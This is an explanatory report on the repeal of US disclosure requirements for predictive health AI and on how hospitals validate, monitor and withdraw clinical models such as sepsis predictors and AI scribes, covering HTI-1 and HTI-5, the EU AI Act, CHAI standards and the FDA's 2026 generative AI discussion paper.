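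A developer that has to report how its model performs on outside patients also has a reason to run the test, and may improve the model before publishing the result. HTI-1 weakened this incentive by accepting "unavailable" as an answer, although missing results would still look bad beside a competitor's figures.

### The proposal to repeal it

In December 2025, the government published its HTI-5 proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), which would remove all 31 attributes and the risk-management duty. The change was part of a much larger cut. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the office wanted to eliminate 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one containing what officials now called the "AI model card" requirements.

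Some of the reasons were political. President Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI and told agencies to reconsider actions taken under it. ASTP/ONC had proposed HTI-1's disclosure requirements more than six months before Biden signed that order. The office acknowledged that the rule did not originate with the order but said that the two shared many assumptions and objectives. Officials also gave practical reasons, which relate to each step of the original argument.

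Officials complained that disclosure itself was burdensome and applied unevenly, but they did not accuse developers of leaving attributes blank or filling them with vague language. Developers had told the office that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. Part of the burden came from a related requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item on a national list of standard health data. The list includes telephone numbers and their type, which few models are likely to need. Officials proposed to shorten the list, and could have done so without changing the attributes.

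The complaint about uneven reach came from the EHR Association, the trade association of health record software companies. In an April 2025 letter it called it "simply unacceptable" to impose rigorous requirements on certified software but not on the many other technology companies in the field. The complaint was reasonable, since a hospital comparing its record supplier's sepsis model with a startup's would have had 31 attributes for the first and perhaps only marketing material for the second. But this unevenness is as good an argument for extending the duty as for ending it. ASTP/ONC replied, in effect, that it could not extend the duty because the law limits its power to treat similar products alike. It had tried to encourage wider disclosure in its first draft of HTI-1 in April 2023. Repeal puts the two suppliers on an equal footing but leaves the hospital with less information about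 the record supplier's model.

### Whether anyone read the attributes

In the most quoted part of the proposal, ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute since the beginning of 2025. It added that, according to developers, most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with the information while caring for patients.

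The statement about time is plausible, but the officials took it from the same EHR Association letter. The association's members were the companies that wanted the duty removed, and it sent the letter about three and a half months after the attributes became available, when their customers had barely begun to use them.

The lack of public evidence is harder to interpret, because HTI-1 did not require developers to count how often anyone opened the attributes, and nobody else had a system to measure this. A hospital committee that reads a developer's validation results and decides to leave a sepsis model switched off has no reason to announce its decision. Researchers who wanted to study such decisions would have had to recruit hospitals, wait for the decisions, and publish the results, all within a year.

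A lack of public reports counts against the attributes only to the extent that their use would have been reported. Suppose an official initially thinks committees are equally likely to use the attributes widely or ignore them. If wide use had a one-in-ten chance of producing public evidence within the first year, a year without any should lower the official's estimate of wide use from 50% to about 47%. If the chance was nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9%. The true chance was probably closer to one in ten because hospitals buy software so privately, so the lack of reports is weak evidence.

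ASTP/ONC had better evidence for some of its other proposals. It wanted to drop a requirement for software that helps clinicians merge incoming medicine lists into a patient's record, and argued that the function was so well established that developers would keep it anyway. It cited reports from three large developers, including Epic's count of 66 million medicines that its customers had reconciled. It offered no equivalent count for the attributes. It could have asked the same companies how many users had opened them, or surveyed a few hundred hospitals, before concluding that there was no interest in them.

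Supporters of the attributes cannot claim much more. They had no published count either, and it is fair to ask a government that imposes costs on an industry to show some benefit. The first year's experience supported a decision to start measuring.

According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes. Some objected that officials had considered the wrong readers. The people who need this information are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who decide whether to switch a tool on and later check whether it performs as the vendor promised. They have time to study the information, and some of them can interpret an AUC. If one committee reads the attributes and rejects a poor sepsis model, every nurse in the hospital benefits without needing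 to read them.

This is the best reply to the argument that clinicians lack time. It does not fully answer the officials' case, because they had also found no evidence that administrators used the attributes. A count of comments is also a poor guide to opinion, since people who feel strongly are more likely to write. Still, the comments revealed a use for the attributes that a survey of bedside clinicians would have missed.

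In a comment to the office, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Most shoppers ignore the label on most packets, but some read it closely because they have diabetes or an allergy. The comparison is limited, however, because HTI-1 let developers choose how to measure accuracy. Food makers must state sugar in a standard unit, so shoppers can compare two cereals.

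### Better choices and healthier patients

ASTP/ONC also wrote that it had no public evidence that the attributes had led hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test algorithms on local data. It concluded that its earlier belief in the attributes' value to hospitals "was incorrect". The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, for much the same reasons as before.

A better reason to doubt the third step is that hospitals often have little choice. The attributes covered tools supplied with the record software, and a hospital cannot easily replace its record system just because the sepsis model in it is mediocre. Its practical options are usually to leave the model off, move the warning threshold, or buy a separate model that HTI-1 did not cover. The attributes could help with the first two decisions, but they could do less to promote the competition between models that ONC had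 in mind when it spoke of hospitals selecting more accurate ones.

Officials said that patients were not receiving the benefits estimated in 2024. The $3 billion was the upper estimate for a ten-year period, and the attributes had been available for one year. Nobody had compared sepsis deaths or costs between hospitals that used the attributes and hospitals that did not, so the forecast had been neither confirmed nor refuted. It was speculative from the start because it assumed, without evidence from any earlier disclosure rule of this kind, that disclosure would lead hospitals to use better models.

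### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It scaled back much of the proposal, removing 14 of the 60 criteria instead of 34. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office revised seven more. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements but repealed the attributes as proposed.

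*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that, to be certified, developers no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or manage and mitigate the risks of their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of the rule and 1 January 2027 for three of its amendments. GAO was checking whether the department had followed the required procedure, and its statement that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation comes from the department.

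ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes its general purpose as removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements". ONC expects developers to spend the time they save on what hospitals and doctors need, and expects cheaper certification to bring in more competitors. Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for removing the attributes in particular: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value.

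The estimated savings of $1.55 billion and the $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis models measure different things. The $1.55 billion covers every change in HTI-5, of which the attributes are one part. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, with future years discounted at 7%, and the first ten years account for only about $760 million of it. The $3 billion was the top of a range and depended on all four steps of the argument. Software companies save the cost of compliance, whereas patients, hospitals and insurers would have gained from fewer or shorter episodes of sepsis.

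The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule on the day of its release, saying that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that had worried its members. It did not mention the model cards.

Developers are still free to publish the attributes. ASTP/ONC had argued that developers would keep other functions after the requirements ended, because removing them would be expensive and would annoy customers. That reasoning may also apply to the screens that display the attributes, but not to the contents, which someone has to revise each time the model changes. A screen that still shows validation results for a version replaced two years ago could be worse than a blank one.

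Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update. A hospital could ask for CHAI's model card instead. Under HTI-1, a rural hospital got the same 31 attributes as Duke or Mayo, but it will probably get less under private contracts.

The commentary also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override a tool. Its example comes from Medicare, which is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure rose to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the decisions that the AI had not approved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. HTI-1 did not apply to these tools, which are not part of a hospital's record software, but the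 example shows how much a buyer can learn by counting what happens in use. The attributes covered such counts only under performance on local data, and a developer could say that it had none.

### What American developers still have to disclose

ONC's argument that other rules will protect patients depends on what those rules cover. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, including Aidoc's tool for finding bleeds on CT scans. The labelling of these devices must not be false or misleading, and it must give adequate directions for use. The agency also publishes summaries of the evidence for many of the devices it authorises, which hospitals can compare with the claims on a vendor's model card.

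In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on labelling for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers explain in plain language that the device uses AI, what the AI does, what its inputs and outputs are, and how far it automates the task. Makers should also describe the data used to develop and test the model, its performance, its known limitations, and the plan for monitoring it after installation. An appendix contains a sample model card that makers can adapt. The recommendations largely cover the same subjects as the 31 attributes, but guidance is not binding, even when final, so a maker can meet the law in another way or leave out the card.

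The larger problem is that many of the tools inside health record software fall outside the FDA's review, as Nonalgorithmic notes, because Congress's definition of a medical device excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. For those tools, the main federal protection left is the rule against discrimination.

That rule applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal money, not to the companies that sell them software. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The attributes developers had to disclose included whether the model used race, sex or date of birth, which could have given providers part of the answer. The repeal removes the developers' duty to supply some of the information that hospitals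 still need to meet their own duty. The nondiscrimination rule also doesn't help a hospital whose sepsis model performs equally badly for all groups of patients.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction, at least in its legislation. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to prepare technical documentation and instructions for use. The AI Act adds requirements specific to AI and specifies who receives each document.

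The technical documentation is for regulators and the assessment bodies. The developer uses it to describe how the system works, its training data, the tests and their results, the risks, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The instructions for use go to the hospital. They must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the measures used to assess it, foreseeable risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also explain how staff can interpret the output and oversee the system, and what maintenance it needs. Separating the two documents lets a developer show a regulator commercially sensitive details that it would refuse to give a customer.

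The Act also addresses the weakest step in the American argument, which was the hope that somebody would read the disclosures ONC required. Under the Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must take measures to follow the system's instructions and must monitor how it operates. A European hospital that ignores the instructions for its sepsis model could therefore be breaking the law. This does not guarantee that anyone will read the instructions carefully, but it gives the hospital a reason to assign the job to someone.

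The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. On either date, the European duties begin after the American one has ended. A company that sells the same device in both markets will still have to write the European documents, so an American hospital could ask for a copy of the instructions.

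## How a model is validated for the place where it will be used

The accuracy figures in a vendor's documents usually come from other hospitals' patients. A hospital that wants to know how a sepsis model will perform on its own wards has to test it there, or persuade the vendor to do so. Standards writers broadly agree that testing should start with old records and move gradually towards live care.

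### From old records to live care

| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The developer tests the model on patients from the same source as the training data, but held back from training | Whether the model learned general patterns or memorised its training patients | Whether those patterns hold anywhere else |
| External validation | Someone tests the finished model on patients from another place or time | Whether it can work outside its original setting | Whether it will work at a hospital unlike the test site |
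| Local validation | The hospital or vendor runs the model on the hospital's own past patients | Its likely accuracy at that hospital | Whether live data arrive in time, and how staff will respond |
| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but the people treating them do not see its output | Whether it works on live data, and how many warnings to expect | How staff will respond |
| Clinical trial | Researchers compare patients whose clinicians have the tool with similar patients whose clinicians do not | Whether the tool improves care or outcomes | Whether a later version, or another hospital, would get the same result |
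| Monitoring | Staff keep measuring performance after launch | Whether performance has changed | Often, why it has changed |

The sepsis score that gave points for a lactate test would probably pass internal validation, because the hospital's doctors order the test for the same reason throughout its records. External validation could reveal the problem, but "external" refers only to the patients, so a vendor can do the validation itself and choose a hospital where it expects good results.

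Old records can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because they contain information that clinicians did not have at the time. For example, hospitals often code a diagnosis only after the patient has gone home. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) therefore includes a question about whether every input will be available when the model has to make its prediction. A silent trial, also called shadow deployment, tests this directly and exposes problems such as laboratory results that reach the model an hour late.

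ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, asks that clinical trials have a relevant comparator, a meaningful endpoint and steps to minimise bias. For a sepsis model, the comparator could be usual care and the endpoint deaths within 30 days. Few hospitals would record enough deaths to run such a trial alone, since most patients never develop sepsis and most who develop it survive.

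The academic reporting guidelines follow the same sequence. TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), covers studies that develop prediction models or test their accuracy, including internal, external and local validation. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a tool on real patients. Its checklist includes how clinicians interacted with the tool and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI, by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), covers randomised trials, and its checklist includes the version of the model and how staff handled its inputs.

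Mayo Clinic Platform's *Paving the Road to AI Excellency* (2023) describes CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial plans, SPIRIT-AI, as standards for how researchers conduct and publish AI studies. Researchers can still fully report a badly designed trial, although having to describe the design may prompt some to improve it.

### Measuring performance

When a hospital tests a sepsis model on patients with known outcomes, each patient falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) had sepsis and got a warning, and false negatives (FN) had sepsis but got no warning. False positives (FP) got a warning but didn't have sepsis, and true negatives (TN) had neither. The usual measures of performance are calculated from these counts and from the model's risk scores.

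| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of patients with sepsis who get a warning |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | Share of patients without sepsis who get no warning |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of warnings that are correct |
| Discrimination, as AUC | Probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half | 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance |
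| Overall calibration | Observed cases ÷ sum of the predicted risks | 1 is a perfect match; below 1, the model overestimates risk |

A model can discriminate well between higher-risk and lower-risk patients and still be poorly calibrated. If a software error halved every predicted risk, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. But a hospital that sends warnings at a predicted risk of 10% would then warn only about patients whose predicted risk was at least 20% before the error, and it would miss many cases.

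Overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for half the patients and an 18% risk for the other half, while the true rates are 6% and 14%. The average prediction is exactly right, at 10%, and both groups' predictions are wrong. Testers therefore compare predicted and observed rates at several levels of risk. They can also fit the equation

log-odds of sepsis = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

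where perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, as they are in this example.

### The same model at two hospitals

The share of warnings that are correct depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have sepsis:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

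If 7% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, 10,000 admissions include 700 cases. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 560 of them, along with 930 of the 9,300 patients without sepsis, so about 38% of its warnings would be correct.

At a hospital where 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have sepsis, the model flags 160 of those 200 and 980 of the other 9,800, so only about 14% of its warnings are correct. Nurses there would answer about six false warnings for every correct one, compared with fewer than two at the first hospital.

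The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. At a hospital with milder cases, the model may miss a larger share of them, and only a local test would reveal that.

### How many patients a local test needs

A small test gives an uncertain answer. The approximate number of sepsis cases a hospital needs in order to estimate sensitivity is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

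where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 cases. If 2% of patients have sepsis, that means some 12,300 admissions.

A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would take about four years to collect them, and by then its patients, laboratory equipment and model might have changed. It would need many more admissions to measure the model's sensitivity in a subgroup with the same precision. For patients over 80, it would need about 61,500 if they account for a fifth of sepsis cases.

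Small hospitals can still learn a lot from a year's records. With 60 sepsis cases, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 10 points either way, which is too wide to choose between two good models but narrow enough to identify a bad one. If the model catches only 20 of the 60, its sensitivity is plausibly between roughly 21% and 45%, so the vendor's claim of 80% is not credible. Because the hospital has nearly 3,000 patients without sepsis, it can also measure specificity to within about one point and estimate how many false alarms to expect. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases to measure sensitivity more precisely, but this could hide differences between them.

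### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation of a clinical prediction model came out when hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model, which Epic had built into its health record software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

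Their test found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At a warning threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, missing 1,709. Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. Doctors had already begun treating many of the flagged patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group a warning could have helped most.

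Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not tuned the model to the hospital before testing it. The objection is partly valid, since a different threshold would have caught more cases or produced fewer false alarms. But changing the threshold could not have done both, and it does not alter the AUC.

The result from one hospital might also have been atypical. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in a single network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Even the highest was below Epic's range, and the spread suggests that the model's performance at one hospital is not a reliable predictor of its performance at another in the same network.

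Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the Michigan results how the current version performs.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) later explained part of the original model's weakness, using records of 77,582 Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before the doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much like the score that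 gave points for a lactate test.

Even so, a weak model can help if staff respond well to it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist saw warnings from Epic's model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 without. A hospital that checked only the model's AUC would have missed this benefit, although the result doesn't make the model more accurate. The trial covered one emergency department, where staff had a clear procedure for acting on each warning, and its main result was speed of treatment.

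### What the standards ask for before launch

CHAI gives the most detailed procedure. The draft Assurance Standards Guide, published by CHAI (2024) in June 2024, divides a model's life into six stages:

1. Define the problem, consider solutions without AI, and decide whether to build, buy or find a partner.
2. Design the system and its place in clinical work, including how staff can override it.
3. Prepare the data, then train and tune the model.
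4. Assess the model through local validation and a silent trial, train the staff who will use it, and check that it meets the relevant regulations.
5. Run a small pilot in live care and compare the actual benefits, risks and costs with those expected.
6. Deploy the model more widely, monitor it, and audit it to decide whether to keep, refine or retire it.

The full version is now called CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2025). Four checklists accompany the stages, for use during planning, before the pilot, before wider deployment and during monitoring. The pre-pilot checklist has 178 questions. A "reporter" collects the evidence for each answer, and a "reviewer", who may be an executive or an outsider, judges whether it meets the criterion fully, partly or not at all.

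For a sepsis model, some of the most useful questions are about local performance. CHAI asks whether anyone has tested the model on patients representative of the place where it will be used, and whether there are confidence intervals and clear thresholds for action. Testers should check calibration in the whole sample and compare it between sites and subgroups. CHAI also asks for evidence that the model improves on current practice and that a simpler method, such as a fixed rule, would not do as well. The comparison with a simpler method is easy to skip, but it could save a hospital a lot of money.

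CHAI illustrates the procedure with a tool for children with asthma. In the example, emergency admissions fall after the tool is introduced, but Black patients have more admissions than others at the same risk threshold. The tool would have passed a checklist that covered only overall accuracy, but the reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks what the threshold is and why the team chose it.

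CHAI describes the checklist as an aid to judgement, not a pass-fail test, and sets no minimum for sensitivity or calibration. This is reasonable because a false alarm from a sepsis model does much less harm than one from a tool that recommends surgery. But it also lets two hospitals with the same evidence reach opposite decisions, and a hospital under pressure to launch can mark many criteria "partial" and launch anyway.

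The number of questions is itself a problem, even though CHAI had already cut the list by surveying its members and keeping mainly the items that at least half of them rated "extremely important". CHAI did not expect every practice to be feasible, and it suggests that small clinics look for vendors that already follow the practices, or consult outside experts. Pennic (2026), in *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*, reports that in May 2026 CHAI released playbooks with baseline controls for governing AI, which more than 150 people from over 100 organisations helped write. CHAI intended the playbooks to suit community clinics as well as large teaching hospitals.

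The Health AI Partnership organises its advice around the decisions a hospital must make. Before launch, staff identify a problem, consider whether AI is a sensible part of the solution, choose measures of success, design the new workflow, and gather evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair in their own setting. They then plan the rollout and train the users. Choosing the measures before seeing results is particularly valuable because it stops the hospital from later picking whichever figure looks best.

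FUTURE-AI (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. Its 30 recommendations cover explanations as well as testing. It recommends that developers define the settings where the tool will be used and how those settings differ, test it on external data, and then show that it works at each local site. Developers should also collect the patient characteristics needed to check for bias, and test the tool against variations it will meet in practice, such as different scanners or poor-quality images. FUTURE-AI grades each recommendation separately for research prototypes and for tools close to deployment.

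The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, writes its standards mainly for developers. Its 2021 standard on trustworthy healthcare AI, ANSI/CTA-2090, groups requirements under human trust (such as ease of use and explanation), technical trust (such as data quality and bias) and regulatory trust. In 2025 the association added a standard for verifying and validating predictive health tools. Verification checks that software meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need. A sepsis model could calculate every score as specified and still fail validation because the scores don't predict sepsis.

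### Drift, monitoring and withdrawal

A model's performance can change even when nobody modifies the model. This is called drift, and it can happen because patients become older or sicker, doctors start ordering a test more often, or a laboratory changes the units in which it reports a result.

Covid-19 caused sudden drift, whereas most drift is slower and harder to notice. The University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis warnings in April 2020 because patients with Covid were setting off so many. Wong and colleagues found a similar surge at 24 American hospitals, where daily warnings rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

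In its monitoring checklist, CHAI (2024) asks hospitals to set and justify a threshold for significant drift that is low enough to catch problems before they cause widespread harm. The people responsible should receive automatic alerts. If staff have to check performance by hand, the hospital should decide in advance how often. CHAI also wants separate criteria for changes within and between subgroups, because a model can get worse for one group while its overall figures stay the same.

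It supplies no thresholds, and choosing one is hard. The sepsis model from the candid card flags one patient in five, and 20% of its warnings are correct. The developer promised a review if that share fell below 15%. At a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, the model would give about 200 warnings, and chance alone would trigger a review roughly one month in 30. At a hospital with 100 admissions and 20 warnings a month, chance would trigger a review about one month in five. The smaller hospital could combine several months' figures, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

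A model can also appear to drift because it is working. If a warning prompts early antibiotics and the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, the warning will count as a false alarm, so the model may appear less accurate when staff respond well to it. Researchers could avoid this by withholding warnings for a random group of patients, but few hospitals would want to do that once they believe a model works. An easier, partial remedy is for clinicians to review a sample of apparently false warnings and judge whether the patient was becoming ill.

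Some of CHAI's monitoring questions cover whether users ignore the tool, work around it or rely on it without considering other information. These behaviors can be better early signs of trouble than the AUC, because nurses who get six false warnings for each correct one may stop reading them long before anybody recalculates the model's accuracy.

CHAI expects a hospital to have a process for deciding whether to refine or withdraw a faulty tool, and a plan for retiring one that the developer no longer supports. Users should know before the pilot how the hospital would stop using the model. The Health AI Partnership treats updating or decommissioning a tool as a separate decision, and FUTURE-AI recommends periodic audits and updates. Duke went further, asking the developer to write the conditions for stopping use on the model's label.

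A rule for switching off a clinical AI tool needs a numerical threshold and a named person to be enforceable. A hospital might, for example, tell its chief nurse to switch off sepsis warnings if fewer than one in ten is correct for two months running, or if the laboratory feed fails for a day. The hospital also needs the vendor's cooperation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has separate phases for monitoring, incident response and the end of a product's life, along with sample contract language. These terms are much easier to negotiate before purchase than when the hospital wants to remove the product.

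### Testing tools that write text

An AI scribe is harder to test than a sepsis model because it may produce a different note each time it processes the same consultation, and several of those notes may be acceptable. Evaluators therefore need a rubric, a written set of criteria for scoring the notes.

For a scribe, clinicians could listen to each recorded consultation and list the facts that the note must contain, such as current medicines, allergies and follow-up plans. They would then compare the list with the scribe's note and calculate

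omission rate = required facts missing from the note ÷ all required facts

fabrication rate = statements with no support in the consultation ÷ all statements in the note

A scribe's omission rate can be measured per fact or per note, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose 300 consultations each contain ten required facts, and the scribe leaves out 60 of the 3,000. The omission rate per fact is 2%, but if those 60 facts come from 60 different consultations, one note in five is incomplete. Evaluators should report both figures and record how serious each error is, because some errors, such as omitting a penicillin allergy, could kill a patient.

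Rare fabrications are hard to rule out. If evaluators find no invented medicines in 300 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a hospital system that produces 1,000 notes a day would file about ten with invented medicines daily.

CHAI has begun to write tests for particular uses, and in December 2025 it released guides and testing frameworks for health advice chatbots, prior authorisation, finding information in health records, and clinical decision support (CHAI, 2025). For the chatbots, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends comparing answers from different models or instructions, measuring how closely they match reference answers, and collecting open feedback on their usefulness. Matching a good reference answer is some evidence of accuracy. People's preference for one answer over another is weaker evidence,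 because they may prefer a fluent, reassuring answer to a correct one that tells them to see a doctor.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA set out a broader approach on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and took comments until 19 October. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the document is not guidance, changes no policy and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal power to take the actions the paper discusses.

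Officials modelled the approach on how doctors qualify. A developer cannot test a chatbot on every possible question, just as a medical school cannot test a student on every possible patient. Validation would start with a broad set of standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, followed by evidence that the device works in realistic clinical conditions, which the agency calls clinical confirmation. Monitoring would continue after sale.

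*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, sets out ten elements of benchmarking. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended role and indicates uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, such as gathering information and calculating doses, and two concern whether performance holds up across repeated runs, different wording and different groups of patients. The tenth applies only to agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Refusing reasonable requests or sending everyone to the emergency department would count as failures, so a developer could not pass by making the device too cautious.

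The FDA would test the finished product, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This makes sense for an AI scribe, because a language model's high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that the scribe built on it will record a patient's allergies. The FDA also acknowledges that questions from public tests may have appeared in the model's training data. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the agency asks whether independent organisations could keep test data that developers never see.

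For clinical confirmation, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' review of the device's answers
- prospective studies

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts software that scores future heart risk with software that directs a patient to seek emergency care. The second needs closer scrutiny because the patient may act on the advice immediately.

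When no single answer is correct, evaluators also have to choose what to compare the model with. Wilson Sonsini reports that the options include an established clinical standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, and the performance of ordinary clinicians. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive. For a scribe, that would mean comparing its notes with the ones that tired doctors type at the end of the day, which also have omissions. A hospital that compared the scribe's notes with perfect ones could reject a tool that would improve its records.

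Lenz, a regulatory specialist, thinks the FDA should first have explained how to specify what a device must do when its answers vary and its components keep changing. Developers normally derive their pass marks from such a specification. Without one, a vendor could set an omission rate of 5% as acceptable simply because its scribe achieves 4%. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper does not clarify which generative tools count as medical devices. Many scribes may not, and hospitals would then have to run or commission these tests without the FDA's help.

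### When another model does the grading

Testing a scribe mostly takes clinicians' time, so vendors increasingly use a second language model to score the notes. That model also makes mistakes, and the formula for sepsis warnings applies to it. Suppose it catches 90% of notes with an omitted medicine and correctly passes 95% of the rest. If 2% of notes have such an omission, then out of every 1,000 notes it flags 18 of the 20 with an omission and 49 of the 980 without one. In total it flags 6.7% of notes, more than three times the true rate.

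A monthly update that raises the true rate to 6% would raise the reported rate only to 10.1%. The scribe's errors have tripled, but the grader's figure has gone up by half. An evaluator who knows the grader's own sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first month, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 2%. To find the grader's error rates, clinicians have to score a sample of the same notes without seeing the grader's results. The sample must include notes that the grader passed, because any errors it missed would be in those notes. Clinicians also need to repeat the check when the grader changes or the scribe starts making new kinds of mistakes.

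The FDA appears willing to accept language models as graders. It expects a human expert who scores the answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the agency writes that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". By that standard, a scribe vendor could not use the same company's language model to write the notes and grade them. If two copies of a model both misinterpret a drug name, the grading will not catch the error.

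Graders could also make frequent monitoring practical. The FDA is considering three methods for use after sale: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. The vendor could use a grader to retest the scribe overnight on stored consultations after each monthly update. If the old and new versions were tested on different consultations, the vendor would need about 370 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% in the share of notes missing a medicine. Testing both versions on the same recordings would usually require fewer.

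The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain business from this trade, strongly favours it, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. The argument is reasonable for an AI scribe whose notes a doctor checks, but much weaker for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because the first patients would bear the risk and may not recognise a mistake. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

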